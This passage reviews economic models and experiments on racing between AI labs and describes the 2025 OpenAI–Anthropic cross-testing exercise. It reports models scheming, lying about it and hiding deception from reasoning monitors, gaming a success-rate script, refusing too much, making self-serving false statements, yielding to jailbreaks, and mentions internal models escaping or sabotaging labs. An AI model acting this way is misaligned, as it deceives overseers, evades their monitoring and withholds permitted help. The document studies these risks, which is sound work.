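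Fudenberg and Koh describe two ways to sustain pacing. In the first, as in the repeated testing game, labs threaten to race permanently if any lab leaves the agreed path. The second does not require labs to remember past conduct. A lab that is behind races to catch up, the leader waits for it when that is worthwhile, and the two then pace together. Labs don't need to punish each other because waiting is in the leader's own interest.

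Neither method helps much if safety is already far behind. With a hazard rate of 9%, two evenly matched labs pause for safety to catch up only if that will take less than about 15 months. If it will take longer, they do better to keep racing, because pausing would mean giving up growth while still facing the danger.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because labs have to slow down less. If safety advanced at 80% of the labs' top speed instead of half, the two cutoffs would fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%, and pacing would be the only stable outcome at a hazard rate of 9%. More patience can also help if the hazard grows as labs move further above the threshold. But when the hazard grows this way, even very fast safety research does not rule out racing, because racing labs would be only slightly ahead of safety and face little danger.

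In the model, labs race when the danger is low, but even a 3% chance of disaster each year adds up to about 26% over ten years. The labs accept this risk because they consider only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if labs also considered the harm to society.

Labs that cooperate to raise their profits may still choose a dangerous arrangement over a safe one. When a lab's own progress is profitable enough, both labs can earn more by taking turns than by pacing, with one racing above the threshold while the other waits. Each lab keeps to its turn because breaking the arrangement would set off an all-out race.

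Some of the model's assumptions also favor cooperation. Both labs know exactly where the safety threshold is, so they never disagree about whether an AI system has crossed it. In practice, one lab could mistake such a disagreement for cheating. The threshold also rises without the labs having to do or fund safety research, so neither can free ride on the other's.

### Hidden progress

Everything so far assumes that each lab can see its rival's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then add a deployment lag, *L*. A new model earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only after *L* has passed.

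A lab that secretly starts racing gains on its rival at rate 1 − *g* until the rival notices and starts racing too. After a lag of *L*, its lead is (1 − *g*)*L*. The rival's retaliation stops this lead from growing but doesn't erase it, because both labs now move at top speed. In the example, a one-year lag gives the cheating lab a lead equal to six months of full-speed progress, which adds about 5% to its profit for as long as both labs survive.

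Fudenberg and Koh give a formula for the longest lag at which pacing can last. Applied to the example, it gives these limits:

| Hazard rate above the threshold | Longest deployment lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 5% a year | None |
| 6% a year | 11 months |
| 7% a year | 2.0 years |
| 9% a year | 6.1 years |
| 10% a year or more | Any |

Joint racing is an equilibrium no matter how long a lab takes to detect that its rival is racing. When the hazard rate is high enough, joint pacing is also an equilibrium at any detection lag, because a lab would not want to race even if its rival never found out. A few months of secrecy matter most when pacing is only slightly better than racing.

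The calendar times in the table depend on how fast AI advances. If progress, danger and discounting all ran ten times as fast, each limit would be a tenth as long, and the 11-month limit would fall to about one month. A delay in release that seems harmless when models improve slowly could therefore undo pacing when they improve quickly.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. An embedded evaluator, an outside safety assessor with ongoing, employee-like access to a lab, could shorten the lag, and they give METR as an example. This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, but in that model each team chooses its level of safety only once, so the information only helps it decide whether to gamble. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lab can also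 use the information to respond when a rival speeds up, and labs are deterred from cheating because they expect that response.

The assumption that hidden models are harmless until deployment may be wrong. If an internal model could escape or sabotage the lab's work, a lab that raced in secret would face that danger sooner. This might make cheating less attractive, but secret racing would also expose everyone else to a danger they could not see.

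### When nobody wants to stop first

*Racing to Ruin* models a harder kind of restraint, in which a lab that stops can never start again. In the model, the danger comes only from developing more advanced technology, not from using what exists, so it ends when the last lab stops. Labs that stop keep earning money from what they have already built.

When each lab can immediately see the other stop, the race has a limit. Past a certain point, a lab would not want to continue even if its rival's technology stayed where it was. A lab that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so neither goes any further. Competition can still make labs continue for much longer than they otherwise would. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with illustrative numbers, labs whose market shares did not depend on their technology would stop after about 1.0 unit of time. If better technology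 also wins market share, the more advanced lab stops somewhere between 1.9 and 3.5 units.

The limit can disappear if labs are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A lab that stops first loses ground while its rival continues, and remains exposed to the danger its rival creates. If the average delay is long enough, racing forever becomes stable and disaster is certain to happen eventually.

Labs may also doubt that their rivals would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh model this by letting each lab think the other might be a "crazy type" that always races. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, the labs may either stop immediately or race until disaster. When trust is high, the probability that two rational labs race forever becomes very small.

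Better monitoring does not always help in this version. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection means a lab loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. If both labs wait, neither stops early. A lab can stop first and rely on its rival to respond promptly only if detection is faster still. The problem arises partly because stopping is permanent, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* is probably the better guide for labs considering a temporary slowdown.

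### A prize for one lab and a hazard for all

Gan models three labs during a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 5% of its computing power for safety research, chooses a share for capability research and leaves the rest for customers. These shares stay fixed throughout, while each lab's computing power doubles every six months.

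Danger comes both from having a capable model and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both kinds of danger. Slowing down therefore reduces danger by letting a lab reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but adds danger by keeping the lab at that level longer. In Gan's calibration, if safety knowledge did not grow over time, delay would only add danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs down.

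A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three labs. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a prize for commercial leadership worth three times what each lab is worth without it. A lab that arrives one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% when all three are level.

Whether labs race or coordinate depends on how each lab weighs one more month of delay. The delay lowers a lab's expected value by 2.75%, of which 0.25% comes from receiving the payoff later and 2.5% from a lower chance of winning. But a lab that slows down alone reduces only the hazard from its own research, which is a third of the industry's total. It will therefore accept the delay only if the same delay at all three labs would reduce total hazard by at least three times as much, or about 8.3 percentage points.

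A common rule, meaning a limit that binds every lab at once, changes this calculation. All three labs arrive later, so nobody's chance of winning falls, and the delay reduces the danger at every lab. The month is then worth accepting if it reduces total hazard by just 0.25 points. Gan's main results follow from the difference between these two hurdles:

| | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
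|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The model calculates the 69 months, but Gan took the 18-month race and its 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would put half of their computing power into capability research, and set the importance of speed so that they would choose to do so. The common rule is far stricter than most readers would expect from the word "pacing", because labs almost stop capability research and advance mainly through growth in their computing power. A delay of at most one year would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

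### One lab's restraint and the effect of audits

If one lab alone adopts the common rule's research share, its two rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. Most of this improvement comes from the careful lab's own research becoming safer, since the risk would fall to about 61% even if its rivals did not respond.

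Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about one firm committing to caution. They find that a credible commitment can leave all firms better off, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In Gan's main case, rivals barely respond when one lab slows down slightly.

In Gan's model, an unenforced joint pledge would not hold. Once all three labs had slowed to the common rule's pace, another month of delay would bring a safety gain worth only 0.25 points, but a lab needs a gain of 8.3 points to accept that delay on its own. Each lab would therefore start to speed up again.

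Safety audits do not remove this incentive. Gan applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, in which companies promised controls and audits but no limit on speed. Suppose audits lead every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power. Capability research becomes less dangerous, so labs raise its share from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75.0% to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1%.

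The rebound in this case is probably too large. A lab that puts 25% of its computing power into safety and 75% into capability research has none left for customers. The lab loses nothing by this in the model because Gan leaves customer revenue out of the lab's payoff, but a real company would lose that income. Labs that had to keep serving customers could not speed up as much, so the risk might fall further than 53.6%.

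A smaller change avoids this problem. If safety research became 25% more productive, risk would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged speed. Labs would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, which would bring the risk back up to 66% and undo about a quarter of the safety gain. Audits could also prevent accidents directly, which Gan does not model. The calculation supports the claim that audits leave the reward for speed in place more strongly than the claim that they do little for safety.

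In Gan's model, the labs would also slow to the coordinated pace without a common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added. Gan treats this as an ideal case. Labs that published late or kept some research private would still have a reason to race. Publishing would also give the findings to foreign competitors, which the model leaves out.

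### Where the calibration breaks down

Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and they depend heavily on quantities nobody has measured. If a head start mattered half as much for winning the prize, labs would use 8% of their computing power for capability research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. If it mattered twice as much, labs would use 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance would be 81%.

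In some scenarios, no value placed on speed makes 50% the share that racing labs would choose. The calibration fails when:

- the takeoff takes less than about 13 months at full speed;
- the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%;
- a 12-month pause at the start would leave that chance above about 49%, compared with 40% in the main case;
- more than about 79% of the danger comes from having capable models, as opposed to training stronger ones.

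These failures do not mean that labs would stop racing. When Gan shortens the takeoff to 9 or 12 months and keeps the importance of a head start at its original value, labs race at the 95% maximum. When the danger is low, labs go past 50% even without a prize, because they are impatient and each counts only part of the shared hazard.

The limit of 11.8% matters because many experts give lower odds of catastrophe. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5% to 10%, although those estimates did not assume a race at full speed. At a risk of 25%, which the calibration can handle, a common rule still reduces the chance of catastrophe to 3.8%, but the share of the difference explained by the prize falls from 65% in the main case to 44%. These shares are averages over two orders, because the result depends on whether Gan removes the prize or the shared-hazard problem first.

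The direction of the result is more robust than its size. If takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, a common rule lengthens it to 84 months and reduces the risk from 75% to 4%. In all of these calculations, labs race faster than they would under a common rule, but the figures cannot be used to predict how much longer a real slowdown should last.

### Why the two papers disagree

The papers make different assumptions about what labs can do and what they are competing for:

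| | *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* |
|---|---|---|
| Number of labs | Two | Three in the main case |
| Choice of speed | Can change at any moment | One research share for the whole period |
| Reward | Profit at every moment | A prize and a lab's remaining value at the end |
| Danger | None at or below the safety threshold; above it, depends on the more capable lab | Some at every speed; each lab adds its own |

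The most important difference between the two models is probably whether labs can respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, labs pace themselves because each expects the other to race if it breaks away. In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share and keeps it, so labs cannot enforce a pledge by threatening to race. Gan acknowledges that strategies that change over time could alter the result.

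*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, supports this reading. It uses the same account of compute, capability and danger but models two countries that can monitor each other and resume development if one cheats. A mutual pause can then be voluntary and stable if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperation. Racing is still an equilibrium too, as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region. The comparison is not exact, because Gan also changes the payoffs when moving from labs to countries.

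How well the threat of retaliation deters cheating also depends on the kind of reward. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, labs earn profits throughout, so a lab that cheats has years of safe income to lose. As in the earlier example of repeated releases, the threat would deter much less if taking the lead once could decide the contest.

Fudenberg and Koh also assume that there is a speed at which danger disappears. This makes pacing very valuable and gives labs a clear standard for judging each other. In Gan's model, going slower reduces the danger gradually, so labs have no obvious point at which to stop slowing down. If there were more than two labs, each would also have to watch several rivals, any of which could start a race. Fudenberg and Koh do not solve the case of more than two labs when labs can slow down and speed up again.

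Even labs that can respond may lose that ability over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a pause during which computing power keeps growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumes research can catch up with the frozen frontier. The country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than 6 after two years. In Gan's example, cooperation requires at least 6.9 months to respond, so the pause is sustainable only until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, while doubling it makes cooperation impossible from the start.

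## Experiments with people and language models playing an AI race

Formal models show what labs would do if they followed their incentives in particular ways, and experiments can test whether people in a similar position behave like that. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people play a race between two companies for small sums of money. Before collecting data, they registered two main predictions: that people would play more safely when the danger to themselves was greater, and that a person's attitude to risk would affect how often they took risks. The data supported neither. The finding in the paper's title comes from patterns the researchers looked for afterwards.

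### The rules of the race

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same moment and then saw what the other had done. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in the round itself, whatever the rival did:

| Payoff to a player | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Plays Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

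The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The company that was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth 2 pence each, and companies that were level split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A company that lost the race kept its small earnings and faced no risk of a setback.

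Races last nine rounds on average. Two companies that always play Safe can therefore expect 59 units each, made up of half the prize and nine rounds at 1 unit. The expected payoffs for companies that never change course are:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Both Unsafe | Safe against an Unsafe rival | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Only both Unsafe |
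| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Both Safe or both Unsafe |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Both Safe or both Unsafe |

Mutual safety is stable when the maximum risk is at least 51.5%, and mutual risk-taking is stable up to 92.1%. At a maximum risk of 10%, the players do slightly better if both take risks, so they face no real dilemma. At 60% and 90%, both outcomes are stable and the game is a Stag Hunt, but playing Safe requires much more trust at 60%. A player choosing between always Safe and always Unsafe should play Safe at 60% only if the rival is more than 68% likely to do so, while at 90% a 3% chance that the rival plays Safe is enough.

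Mutual safety is more fragile once players can change their moves during the race. Against a rival that always plays Safe, a company can play Unsafe once, finish half a step ahead and win the whole prize at little risk. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore added two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one opening with Safe and the other with Unsafe. With these added, always playing Safe is never stable. At 90%, the only stable strategy is to open with Safe and then copy. It succeeds partly because a company that uses it against an Unsafe rival stays half a step behind, loses the race and so avoids the setback. In reality, coming second would not protect a careless lab in this way.

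### What people did

The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and included 338 of them in the main analysis. From the second round on, participants played Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. The registered comparison was between 60% and 90%, and behaviour was almost the same at both levels, even though a player needs far less trust in the rival to choose Safe at 90%. Most players were therefore probably not calculating their best strategy. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain payment to a coin flip between 2 and 70 units, but this choice did not predict how they played.

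Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% version after seeing the earlier results. Participants played Unsafe more often in this version, but the difference was statistically significant only before adjusting for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups also played at different times, and 69% of participants in the 10% version came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% version.

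In the exploratory analysis, the researchers used 2,888 decisions to study what came before an Unsafe choice. The table compares the fullest version of this analysis with their preregistered regression testing attitudes to risk. Positive coefficients mean Unsafe play was more likely.

| Before the choice | Exploratory regression | Registered regression |
|---|---|---|
| Rival had just played Unsafe | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 0.282 (p = 0.057) |
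| Player was one step further ahead | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |
| Player had just played Unsafe | −0.193 (not significant) | −0.620 (p < 0.001) |

Because the regressions include interactions, each figure applies to a particular situation. The 0.607 figure is for players who had just played Safe and were in an otherwise average position. If such a player had a 50% chance of playing Unsafe after the rival played Safe, the chance rose to about 65% after the rival played Unsafe. The position effect applies when both players had just played Safe. In that case, being one step behind would raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 57%.

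The response to the rival is the stronger result, but it shrinks by half in the registered regression, which accounts for some pairs taking more risks than others throughout. Two risk-takers who happen to be paired will make matching choices even if neither responds to the other. Fernández Domingos and Han describe the coefficients as associations, not causal effects.

Exploratory results are weaker evidence because p-values are meant for tests that researchers choose in advance, and anyone who examines enough patterns will find some that are due to chance. The evidence on race position is especially sensitive to the choice of test. Position appears in four versions of the exploratory regression and is significant at the 5% level in only one. In the two simpler versions, being ahead goes with slightly more Unsafe play rather than less. Even in the fullest version, the coefficients imply that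 players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival took slightly more risks when ahead.

Winners also played Unsafe more often than losers, because the rules let a company get ahead only by playing Unsafe more often than its rival. Each extra Unsafe choice is worth half a step, so a player who is one step behind faces a rival that has played Unsafe two more times. This makes it hard to tell whether a trailing player who chooses Unsafe is afraid of falling behind or is retaliating. An experiment could separate the two motives by giving a randomly chosen player a head start.

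### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, repeated the race with language models in place of people. Seven models played against copies of themselves, each producing 60 records of one player's choices, which the researchers compared with 340 human records. A program tracked progress and payoffs and showed each model the maximum risk, the state of the race and the previous moves.

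Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, while three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The language models also differed in how they responded to risk. The table gives the percentage of Unsafe choices, counted from the second round on for people and over the whole race for the language models. The last row comes from a theoretical model in which players copy successful strategies.

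| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.0 | 55.8 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0 | 80.1 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0 | 72.3 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8 | 70.8 | 62.6 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7 | 49.6 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3 | 15.1 | 14.5 |
| Theory | 99.2 | 98.0 | 1.9 |

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to risk, playing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. People's choices were far from the theoretical prediction, and Fernández Domingos and Han could fit their model to the human data only by assuming that players barely responded to differences in payoff.

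GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human one, but the averages don't show how much people varied. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns, all of which people used. Claude Opus 5's games all fell into two of them, both beginning with mutual safety. People's and Claude Sonnet 5's choices depended mainly on the rival's last move, while GPT-5-nano's depended more on its position in the race. A researcher who used language models as stand-ins for people could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the model.

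The wording of the prompt mattered even more. Pham and colleagues added a sentence describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's behaviour in this game is therefore weak evidence of any stable attitude to risk. Unsafe play did not rise steadily as the number of players increased from three to five. However, the payoffs and the length of the prompt also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of competition.

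Some models may not have understood the game. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs 17% of the time. The researchers gave this test only to Qwen, so the results don't show whether the newer models understood the game.

Players in these races could not talk or make promises. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) let language models do so in a repeated security dilemma, a game in which each side may attack because it fears the other will. Conflict fell to 42.5% of games when the models could send public messages. They used the messages to propose rules and appeal to past cooperation, but some announced that they meant to dominate or strike first. Every game with a fixed end led to conflict.

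### Pledges before a shared loss

Economists have studied promises among people mainly with climate agreements in mind. Their games have no race but, unlike the AI-race experiment, include a loss that falls on everyone. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed too few, everyone lost about €15. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

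Twenty groups knew that they needed 150 chips. Eighteen of them avoided the loss, and 98% of their players gave at least what they had pledged. Another 20 groups knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, and all of them suffered the loss. They pledged slightly more than the groups with a known threshold, but most players gave less than they had pledged, and the average group contributed fewer than 80 chips. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

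The payoffs explain the contrast. If a group is on course for exactly 150 chips, a player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 but loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip in that range reduces the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each player, or €0.20 with the €0.05 return, which is less than the €1 the chip costs, although the chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore gives players a reason to free ride even if they trust the others to contribute.

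With these payoffs, an expensive chip is worth its price to an individual only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that behaviour changes at such a dividing line. No group avoided the loss when the range was 135 to 165 or 140 to 160, but 40% of groups did when it was 145 to 155, and 80% did when they knew the threshold exactly.

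This matters for pacing because Fudenberg and Koh assume that labs know exactly where the safety threshold is. If labs knew only that danger began somewhere within a wide range of capability, each might see too little benefit in holding back, even if it had sincerely promised to. Better safety tests could then help labs cooperate by showing them more precisely where to stop.

Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether better information can rescue cooperation partway through a game in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. They put 240 people into groups of six. Each group had ten rounds to contribute enough money to reach a threshold and avoid losing 90% of what its members had left. Halfway through, some groups learned that the threshold lay within a narrower range than they had first been told.

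| What groups knew about the threshold | Groups that contributed at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | 90% |
| Between $0 and $240 throughout | 30% |
| Between $84 and $156 from round 6 | 40% |
| Between $108 and $132 from round 6 | 70% |

The precise warning significantly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The share of successful groups rose from 30% to 70%, but this increase was not statistically significant because each version had only ten groups. Even after the precise warning, only two of the ten groups contributed the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety.

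### Talking, grading and fining

How players communicate seems to affect whether they cooperate. Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025) reviewed earlier experiments in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*. They found that announcing an intended contribution usually has little effect, while some evidence suggests that free conversation improves cooperation. Announcements can still help in some situations, such as a game by Tavoni and colleagues that Hurlstone and colleagues describe. Some players started out richer than others, and everyone knew the threshold. Pledges made success much more likely because richer players could signal that they would make up for the poorer ones.

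Publicly judging one another had a weaker effect. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, asked 195 students to set a group target, make pledges and contribute toward an uncertain threshold. All players could see each other's contributions, and in some groups they also graded one another, as countries may do informally under the Paris climate agreement. Grading raised pledges more reliably than contributions. It worked best at the end, when contributions were 19% higher than without grading, though this increase narrowly missed statistical significance, and the average chance of the loss was 62% instead of 84%.

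Fines also failed when players could choose their own pledges. Del Ponte and colleagues had 371 participants in Singapore play a game in groups of three that was closer to an AI race than the threshold games. Each player earned more by producing more, but higher total production raised everyone's chance of a disaster that would wipe out their earnings for the round. The best level for the group was 19.2 units each, but a self-interested player would produce 25.8. Players in some groups could pledge a limit, vote on the group's pledges and then decide whether to join the agreement. In some of these groups, members paid a fine for every unit above their own pledge.

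| | No agreement | Pledges | Pledges with fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average production | 23.5 | 23.6 | 24.0 |
| Average pledged limit | – | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Players who joined | – | 85% | 80% |
| Production choices within the pledge | – | 90% | 98% |

Fines made members more likely to keep their pledges, but production did not fall. The average pledge allowed more than people produced without any agreement. Only a third of pledges without fines, and a fifth of those with fines, set a limit below what the player had been producing at the start. Similarly, a company's record of keeping its promises may be weak evidence of restraint if it promised only what it was already doing.

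Other designs did better by limiting this freedom. Del Ponte and colleagues describe an experiment by Schmidt and Ockenfels in which groups contributed more when they negotiated one commitment for everyone than when each player chose their own. In another, by Cherry and McEvoy, an agreement took effect only if everyone joined, and players who broke it lost a deposit. Contributions rose significantly when the deposit was large enough to make free riding unprofitable. Weaker penalties have had mixed results. Like the conditional pledges in Han's earlier theory of commitments, the successful designs combine a reason to join with a penalty for cheating.

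### From participants to companies

Student and online samples are most useful for comparing rules. When researchers assign similar people to different versions of a game, a large difference in behaviour is good evidence that the change in rules caused it. For example, cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain, and other researchers have found the same result in several versions of the game. The size of the effect does not carry over to companies, which face different stakes and costs.

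Companies could respond more strongly to incentives than these participants did, because they have staff to work out the consequences of a decision and investors who may object if it costs them money. In the threshold game, self-interested players would have contributed nothing when the threshold was very uncertain, but students gave about half of what they had pledged. Firms might give less. But they might also be more careful than anonymous strangers, because executives meet repeatedly, employees can resign in protest and customers remember accidents. Experiments with students cannot show which of these pressures is stronger inside a frontier lab.

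The sums in the AI race were also very small. Winning brought £2, and participants could earn at most £5 on top of their fixed payment. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment did not test whether people hold back to protect others. Players saw their rival's move, progress and accumulated risk after every round. A deployment lag would hide this information from real labs for months, and they could not retaliate against a rival's shortcut until they learned of it.

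## The record of joint testing and information sharing

Some labs have let rivals or governments look more closely at their models, though real labs cannot watch each other's moves as players in these games could. In the fullest example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in June and July 2025, and both published their findings that August. OpenAI (2025) called it the first major exercise of its kind between labs.

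### The 2025 cross-test

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. Customers could already use all six models. OpenAI reached the Claude models through Anthropic's public API, the interface that outside developers' software uses. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards, such as filters on requests and answers, because these would have interrupted the tests. The models were still trained to refuse some requests, so testers could see how well that training worked on its own.

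The two companies wanted to know what models tend to do under pressure and did not try to estimate how often they misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI tested whether models follow their operator's instructions when a user tries to override them, resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get around their safeguards), make up facts, or scheme.

| OpenAI's test | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a secret | Users try to extract a password from the model's hidden instructions | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000 |
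| Conflicting instructions | Users press the model over several turns to break its operator's rules | Both Claude models did slightly better than o3 and much better than the rest |
| Jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly above the Claude models; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did clearly worse |
| Facts from memory | Questions about people and general knowledge, with no web access | Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors |
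| Scheming | 13 scenarios, each run 100 times | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least; Opus 4 and o4-mini did worse |

OpenAI designed the scheming scenarios with Apollo Research. In one, a model can get a powerful tool only by promising its supervisor not to use it, and then finds that the tool would produce a much better result. In another, it has to rewrite a script that measures a success rate, knowing it will lose research funding if the script reports the true figure. The tests record whether the model misbehaves and whether it lies about this afterwards. When o3 planned to lie, it usually wrote so openly in its reasoning, while Opus 4 often avoided any mention of deception even as it deceived. This difference, which average scores would hide, would make o3 easier to catch by monitoring its reasoning.

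Models with similar scores also had different weaknesses. In one test, a model acting as a math tutor had to guide a student without giving away the answer. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to outside authority, such as a message invoking a "program director", but often accepted a claim that the tutoring rules had changed during the conversation. o3 did the opposite. A lab that tests only its own models may not discover that a trick they resist works well on other labs' models.

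Anthropic tested the models for cooperation with misuse, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), sabotage, self-preservation and whistleblowing, and found no egregious misalignment in any of them. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report, states that o3 behaved better than Anthropic's own Opus 4 on most measures, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than comparable Claude models to help with harmful requests. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that some answers from these three OpenAI models included detailed instructions for making drugs. But o3 also refused too many requests and sometimes made false statements that served its own interests, according to heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?*.

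### What the results could be used for

Each lab used tests it had built for its own models, which affected the comparison in ways that are hard to correct for. OpenAI found the prompts for the conflicting-instructions test by attacking its own models, then ran them on Claude. Some of the Claude models' lead is therefore to be expected, since they may have weaknesses that nobody had looked for. OpenAI also developed nearly all the scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models, but on those scenarios it found almost no overall difference between the two companies' models.

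The automatic grader also caused problems. After reading many of the jailbreak transcripts, OpenAI's researchers concluded that most of the Claude models' apparent disadvantage against o3 and o4-mini came from grader errors. In one conversation, a landlord asked for a polite way to keep out babies, old people and people with disabilities. Opus 4 replied with lawful criteria for choosing tenants and a reminder about housing law, but the grader counted this as a failure. The grader made such mistakes with every model but more often with Claude, probably because it recognised blunt refusals more easily than tactful ones. Without the manual check, OpenAI might have published a false finding about its competitor.

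OpenAI warned readers not to draw sweeping conclusions from the results. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* quotes Anthropic's researchers describing the science of alignment testing as "new and far from mature." The exercise is better evidence that rivals can find problems in each other's models than that either lab's models were safer.

Neither company had promised to withdraw, restrict or retrain a model that failed, and no launch depended on the outcome because every model tested was already on sale. OpenAI responded to many of Anthropic's criticisms by pointing to GPT-5, which it had launched in early August and described as much better on sycophancy, hallucination and misuse. That may be true, but Anthropic's published tests did not cover GPT-5, so readers had only OpenAI's own claims and test results to rely on. In terms of the simple games described earlier,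 the exercise gave each lab some evidence about whether the other was careful but did not change the reward for carelessness.

Testing released models also does little about deployment lag. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, labs can keep each other to a safe pace because each soon sees when the other speeds up, but cross-testing products that anyone can buy doesn't reveal a speed-up any sooner. The exercise did avoid the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because it focused on how the AI systems behaved and probably taught each company little about how far ahead the other was.

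A lab could run many of these tests through a rival's public API without any agreement, if the rival's terms of service allowed it. The agreement added relaxed safeguards, contact between the two research teams and a commitment to publish. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run and said that shared testing software and standards would make later rounds easier. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, called for other labs to test their rivals' models too, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*.

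### The dispute over access to Claude

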